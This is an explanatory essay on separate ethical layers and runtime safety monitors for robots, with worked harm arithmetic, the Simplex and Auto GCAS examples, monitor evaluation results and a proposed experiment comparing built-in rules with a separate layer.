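Testing for rare and serious harms requires an impractical number of trials. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a driverless car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim about its fatality rate using standard statistics. Conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses evidence from before the trials, reduces this to 69 million. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), strong earlier evidence can reduce testing to a feasible amount. Engineers may also be able to test some complete systems thoroughly if they can automate the tests or have good reason to trust a simulation.

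This earlier evidence could include a proof that a layer follows its rules. It could also include a proof that the controller follows rules built into it, if the controller is simple enough to verify.

### Missed violations and shared errors

Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which would harm someone, and the ethical layer blocks 95 percent of the harmful ones. On average, this reduces the number of harmful actions from 10 to 0.5.

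Now suppose that 4 of the 10 come from perception errors that the layer shares. For example, the robot hasn't detected a resident lying on the floor, so the controller drives on and the layer has no reason to object. The layer misses all four, plus 5 percent of the other six, which leaves 4.3. In general, let $H$ be the number of harmful actions, $s$ the share that come from shared errors, and $m$ the layer's miss rate for the rest. The number that remain is

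$$R=H\,[s+(1-s)m].$$

Perfect rules would only reduce the total from 4.3 to 4. Better perception that prevented half of the shared errors would reduce it to 2.3.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a learned component and its monitor to be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for faults that could affect both or spread from one to the other, and remove their causes. An ethical layer that gets everyone's position from the controller's map would have trouble meeting this requirement, because an error in the map would affect both the layer and the controller.

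With the same figures, the layer's benefit depends heavily on the controller it is added to. Suppose engineers build the rules into the controller, and these also stop 95 percent of the six harmful actions that don't come from perception errors. Without a layer, the robot then carries out 4.3 harmful actions. Adding a layer whose mistakes are independent of the controller's would stop 95 percent of the remaining 0.3, reducing the total to about 4.0.

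The ethical layer prevents 5.7 harmful actions in 10,000 compared with a robot that has no rules, but fewer than 0.3 compared with a robot that has the same rules built in. If the missed harmful actions came from a gap in the written requirements, the layer would prevent no more of them than the built-in rules, because both versions would have the same gap.

### When stopping does harm

The layer will also stop some harmless actions. If it stops 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless ones, it makes about 100 false vetoes, compared with 5.7 correct ones, so about 95 percent of its vetoes are mistakes.

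Many false vetoes would only cause a delay, but some could injure people. A robot that freezes while helping a resident out of a chair might drop her. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) points out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

Let $N$ be the number of proposed actions, $f$ the rate of false vetoes and $q$ the share of false vetoes that harm somebody. If all the harms are equally serious, the layer reduces harm only if

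$$H(1-s)(1-m)>(N-H)fq.$$

In the example with shared errors, the left-hand side is 5.7 and the right-hand side is $99.9q$, so the layer does more harm than good if more than about 5.7 percent of its false vetoes hurt somebody. Designers can reduce $q$ by giving the robot a safer fallback than freezing, such as lowering the resident gently back into her chair.

### Runtime assurance

Control engineers often use a simple, trusted component to override a complex one. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a primary controller, which may be a program or a human pilot, proposes a command. An assurance mechanism passes on the command if it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" among the other names for safety monitors.

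In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a backup controller when it detects an imminent violation. The backup can be much less capable than the primary controller, because it only has to keep the system safe. A safety filter makes smaller corrections. It picks the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed, so a robot going slightly too fast slows down a little instead of braking hard. The filter in *Mechanical Conscience* is similar, but it only penalises violations rather than ruling them out.

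Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out drawbacks of both safety filters and Simplex. Safety filters must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs and can make its commands switch rapidly back and forth. Simplex lets the primary controller operate only where engineers have certified that the backup controller could recover, so a cautious certificate restricts the robot more than necessary.

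Either kind of mechanism has to act while there is still time to prevent the violation. Hobbs and colleagues derive the condition for a vehicle approaching an obstacle. If the vehicle is at distance $d$ and can brake at rate $a$, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v\le\sqrt{2ad}.$$

To be able to stop before hitting a person, a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 1 metre per second at half a metre. A monitor that triggered only when the robot touched somebody could not prevent the collision.

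Arkin's governor occupies the same place in the control system as a Simplex monitor, but it has no backup controller to switch to after a veto. Blocking an action is often enough for a weapon, because holding fire is usually safe for the people it would have hit, but blocking a command would not pull an aircraft out of a dive.

### How well ordinary monitors work

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This rescue, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, is good evidence that such a system can prevent a crash, but we can't tell from one rescue how much the system changes the crash rate.

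Monitors can also protect against faulty software. Jäger and colleagues report that a Simplex design for mobile robots maintained safety despite deliberately introduced faults, and also worked with a controller that had learned by imitation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to control groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Because it checks safety while the system runs, designers don't have to prove the backup controller safe beforehand, as they usually would.

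The results are less impressive when a monitor has to detect errors in learned perception. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure three things:

- *safety gain*, the hazard that the monitor removes;
- *residual hazard*, the hazard that remains;
- *availability cost*, the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

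The first two add up to the hazard that would exist without the monitor. In one test, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a simulated car. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. The test included 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke and sun flare. In another test, a monitor rejected emergency landing sites for a drone if they seemed to contain a road or building.

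The team scored each monitor in two ways.

| Test | What the score is based on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Detection of unsafe sites | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not relevant |
| Drone | Safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not relevant |

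The car's monitor prevented only about four of the eight accidents and cut the car's availability by 80 percent, although it seems effective and not very disruptive when judged by single images. The simulated car stayed stopped after braking, so a car that could start again would probably lose less time.

For the drone, a false veto could be dangerous. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was, even if one of the rejected sites had been safe. In some cases, the landing would have been safer without the monitor.

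*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a program that detects runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the aircraft's position and angle, using sensors other than the camera. Another compares properties of each image, such as its brightness, with those of the training images. The third compares the program's internal values with those from its correct detections. The first monitor doesn't use the images, so errors in them don't affect it, but it can't detect fog or blur in them either. Giving an ethical layer its own sensors would likewise protect only against errors that those sensors could reveal.

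### What ethics could add

A runtime monitor can enforce any limit that engineers can express in terms of what the system measures and does, such as "stay 30 centimetres away from people". "Don't enter a resident's room while she is undressed" is another such limit, though detecting whether she is undressed is much harder than measuring distance. Ethical analysis helps people to write the second rule, which a safety review that considered only collisions would miss. Once the rule is written, an ordinary monitor or the controller can enforce it without any ethical reasoning.

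Ethical reasoning could make more difference when a robot has to help somebody or choose between two harms. A typical Simplex monitor keeps its own system within limits, but it doesn't send that system to stop a stranger from walking into a hole. Winfield's robots did this for their proxy humans. Engineers could add a rescue manoeuvre to the controller or its backup, but they would need a way to decide when the rescue was worth the risk. A component that predicts what would happen to each person and compares the outcomes could help. The NAO trials don't show how much it would help, because they didn't compare the Ethical Layer with a rescue rule built into the controller.

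Ordinary safety design also involves ethical judgements. The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would not have accepted a system that took control without good reason. One pilot thought a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Pilots can interrupt a rescue, select less protection for low flying, or switch the system off.

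The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers don't count a takeover as a nuisance if it happens with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The ranking and this limit balance a pilot's authority against his safety. People chose both in advance, and Auto GCAS applies them without reasoning about ethics.

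### How researchers have evaluated ethical machines

Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. More than half the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half the others tested the machine's output against a standard, such as expert opinion, public opinion or the law. The rest used some form of proof. Only about a quarter of the papers involved a real or simulated robot. The field had no benchmarks and no agreement on what the correct output should be.

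The survey appeared in 2020, before the larger tests of RoboGuard and SLEEC@run.time. Even a machine whose decisions match every expert's may not reduce harm in practice, because the ordinary controller might have avoided the harmful actions anyway, or the robot might misjudge the situation before it applies any ethical constraints.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that researchers have often used moral dilemmas in place of an objective test, counting it as a success if the machine resolves the dilemma as expected. Dilemmas are useful for checking priorities, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that extremely difficult ones are rare in everyday life. A robot that delivers medicine could give a good answer to a dilemma about a runaway tram and still bring someone the wrong tablets.

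Nallur sees no alternative to careful and expensive experiments. To show whether a layer was necessary, an experiment would also need a suitable comparison.

None of the experiments described so far compares an ethical layer with equally well-specified constraints built into the controller. The RoboGuard trials come closest, because they used the same planner with and without the guardrail. The guardrail made a large difference to that planner, but the trials did not test the planner with the same enforceable conditions built into it.

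### The five reasons for separation

Vanderelst and Winfield argue for a separate layer on grounds of standardisation, fail-safe checking, verifiability, adaptability and accountability. Evidence from ordinary monitors supports some of these grounds more than others.

The best example of standardisation is the Robotarium, a laboratory where people can run their own programs on small robots over the internet. A filter prevents the robots from colliding whatever program a user sends, so the staff don't have to verify each one. But the filter isn't standard across different kinds of robot. The F-16 has one automatic manoeuvre for avoiding the ground, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitoring method may not work equally well with a different model or in a different setting. A standard ethical layer would still need testing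 on each type of robot.

The F-16 rescue supports the case for fail-safe checking, but a layer is only useful as a last safeguard if it has correct information, enough time and a safe action to take. The designers of Auto GCAS had to ensure that a navigation fault would not make it turn the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An ethical layer that can force a robot to act needs similar protection.

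Verifiability is the best-supported benefit of an ethical layer. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify an assurance mechanism without analysing all the primary controller's goals. A more complex controller doesn't make verification harder, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time they change the controller. This is a major advantage for robots that learn or receive frequent software updates. The advantage is smaller if the layer itself is complex. Bremner and colleagues' agent, for example, took days to verify even when it compared only three tasks. Any proof also depends on a sufficiently accurate model of the robot and its surroundings.

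Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding an assurance system if a simple controller can meet the requirements, or if ordinary testing or exhaustive checking can give engineers enough confidence. The system would increase the cost and add parts that can fail and ways for attackers to get in. By this standard, a robot that carries medicine along a fixed route may not need a separate layer, but one that uses a language model as its planner probably does.

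Adaptability is a weaker reason to add an ethical layer. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between two levels of protection, but designers can also put adjustable settings inside a controller. Each version of an ethical layer also needs its own evidence. If engineers had to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for both the factory and home versions, they would need about 30,000 trials of each without a failure, unless they could justify using results from one version for the other.

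Both designs can also provide accountability. Auto GCAS has to record data about every activation, and engineers could require similar records from a controller. A separate layer makes it easier to compare what the controller proposed with what the robot did. But if the layer records only its interventions, the records will omit any violations it misses, so investigators would also need data on the actions it allowed. These records could help engineers prevent a repeat of an accident, but not the original one.

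### An experiment to isolate the layer's effect

Researchers could find out whether separation or ethical reasoning makes the difference by building four versions of the same medicine robot.

| | Fixed rules | Ethical reasoning at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the controller | The controller follows a rule for each listed situation | The controller predicts and ranks the effects on people |
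| Separate layer | A monitor enforces the same listed rules | A layer makes the same predictions and rankings, and can override the controller |

A fifth version, with only ordinary collision avoidance, would show how much the ethical requirements help. Every version would use the same sensors and written requirements, and each development team would have the same time and money. Otherwise, the layer might do better only because its designers had worked harder on it.

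People outside the development teams would write the test scenarios with residents and nurses, and agree beforehand which outcomes would count as harmful. They would show the developers half the scenarios and keep the other half secret, to test whether ethical reasoning helps in situations the designers had not considered. The researchers would also introduce perception errors, some affecting only the controller and others both the controller and the ethical layer.

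The experiment would need many hazards. In the earlier example, adding a layer to a controller with the same rules prevented about one harmful action per 35,000 proposed actions, a difference that ordinary errands would rarely reveal. Only 1 in 1,000 proposed actions was harmful, so in a test of harmful actions alone, the layer would prevent about 1 in 35. The researchers could run every version through several hundred hazards in simulation, then use ordinary errands to measure false vetoes and completed deliveries. They would have to repeat some tests with real robots to check that the simulation was accurate.

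If the fixed-rule robots did equally well with and without a separate layer, the layer would have no measurable safety benefit in those conditions, though it might still be easier to verify and update. If the robots with ethical reasoning did better on the secret scenarios, this would support Scheutz's argument that designers can't specify every harm in advance. The researchers would need to check that these robots had not avoided harm only by refusing to deliver the medicine.
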